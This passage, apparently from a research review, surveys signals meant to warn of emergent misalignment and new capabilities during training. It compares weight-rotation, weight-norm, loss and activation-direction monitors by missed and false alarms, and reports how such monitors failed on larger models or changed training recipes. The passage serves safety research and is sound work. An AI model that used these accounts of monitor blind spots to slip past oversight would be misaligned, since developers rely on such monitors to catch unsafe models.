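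*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines the measure that Turner and colleagues used. It is the cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t), where v(t) is the learned vector at step t. The value is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line, 0 when it makes a right-angled turn, and +1 when it reverses. The measure cannot be computed for step 200 until step 205, so if the rotation and the behavioural change happen together, the usable lead is negative.

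Rao and colleagues did not reproduce the link. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The rotation measure spiked at about step 200 in the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misalignment, and there was no similar spike in the later phases. However, they compared the rotation of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a larger adapter trained separately, so the result is a weak test of Turner and colleagues' claim. It does show that the spike does not appear every time a model becomes misaligned.

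Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured the timing of alignment loss in much larger models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code for about 40 steps, and compared each checkpoint with a copy trained on secure code. The table shows the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment, and how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

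| Model | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B base model | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base model | 36 | 99% |

The models learned most of the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early can avoid misalignment. Task progress would be a poor warning sign, though, because only two of the 12 models became misaligned on both seeds, and the others presumably learned to write insecure code too. The last safe step also differed by a factor of two between seeds of the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure a weight-space signal.

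Arnold and Lörch (2025) broke the behavioural change into parts and found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift. Alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked, so a general measure of behavioural change would give some warning but would mostly reflect style. Fierro and Roger compared the weight update during fine-tuning with a direction in weight space associated with misalignment, and could detect emergent misalignment without testing the model's behaviour. Their method requires a known direction, and their evidence covers only models of 7 billion parameters and does not address how early the method could give warning.

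*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* includes a direct test of the weight norm. Its main monitor, whose alarms mostly came at the same checkpoint as the misalignment, follows the model's activations along seven directions such as honesty and harmlessness. The rival signals had the same training data and the same kind of scoring:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
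|---|---|---|
| Seven activation directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight change, single number | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The size of the weight change was no better than the training loss at detecting dangerous checkpoints. Monitoring seven random directions in the activations did little better, missing 43.9% of them, so most of the monitor's advantage came from choosing directions related to alignment.

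### What a consistent lead would buy

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this research could improve safety, because developers who could link classes of ability to measurable thresholds could prepare tests before those abilities appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that developmental interpretability, the field that uses the LLC, aims mainly at explanation and not at predicting capabilities. This may be one reason so few of its signals have measured lead times or false-alarm rates.

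Howe's 15% lead is a share of the time until the ability appears, not of the whole training run. In a 90-day run, it would give 13.5 days of warning for an ability that appeared on the last day, enough time to run dangerous-capability tests, strengthen security around the weights or decide to pause. For an ability that appeared on day 30, it would give 4.5 days. Induction appeared in Pythia after 2.1 billion of 300 billion tokens, which corresponds to about 15 hours into a 90-day run, and 15% of that is a little over two hours.

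The date would also be uncertain. Under Howe's ratio rule, an alarm on day 30 means the event should fall between day 33 and day 41. A developer who prepared for the earliest date would have just over three days to get ready, and might then wait another week for the ability to appear.

The value of early warning also depends on how hard the ability is to test for. A developer who can test for an ability every day will find it within about a day of its appearance, without a forecast. Early warning still helps when the response takes longer than that, for example if it involves new security measures. It would help most with an ability that nobody thought to test for, which only a general signal could warn of.

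A general signal, however, shows only that something is changing. *Trait-space Monitoring* compares runs in which the same models learned either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For one model, the harmless run moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous one, but misalignment in the harmless run stayed below 0.5%. A general signal could still help a developer decide when to run a broad set of tests, provided alarms are rare. No study has counted how many alarms a geometric signal would raise over a full pretraining run.

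### Cost, changing recipes and missing negatives

Estimating the LLC would take a great deal of computation for a large model, so researchers have proposed less demanding measures. Xu compresses each change in the weights by random projection, storing about 100 numbers per checkpoint instead of millions. The resulting ratio was off by 7.4% on average and 20% at worst, which is a large error for a ratio that ranged only from about 1.2 to 1.9.

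*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* replaces the sampler with a formula:

estimate = ½ · Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ are the eigenvalues of a component's Fisher matrix, τ is the inverse temperature and r is the typical size of the perturbation. A steep direction adds almost ½ to the estimate and a flat one adds almost nothing, so one set of eigenvalues gives the estimate at every temperature. Because the formula uses only curvature, it misses quartic directions, as sharpness does.

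Training recipes also change, often to make training more efficient. A signal calibrated in one setting can fail on a new model or recipe. After calibration on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best version of the trait-space monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own runs cut the misses to 16%. Without refitting, the monitor also missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when researchers updated all the weights instead of a small adapter, because internal changes that had taken 60 steps now took 10. Howe's ratio rule can handle changes in speed, but it has passed only one blind test of this kind.

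The last difficulty is that a developer has one large run and no comparable runs in which the ability fails to appear. Howe proposes building a set of blocked runs like those in the two-layer experiments. This works in principle at any scale, but it would take a lot of compute. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate requires 59 runs, so if each used 1% of the main run's compute, the set would add 59% to the compute used for training. Blocking an ability also requires knowing which data it depends on, which is harder for an ability such as deception than for copying repeated text.

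Smaller models would make such a library affordable, and they may be enough for induction, since Aoyama and colleagues found that model size hardly affects its timing. Other transitions depend strongly on size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds. A developer who calibrated an alarm on small models would have had few examples of the transition and no reliable way to test the alarm.
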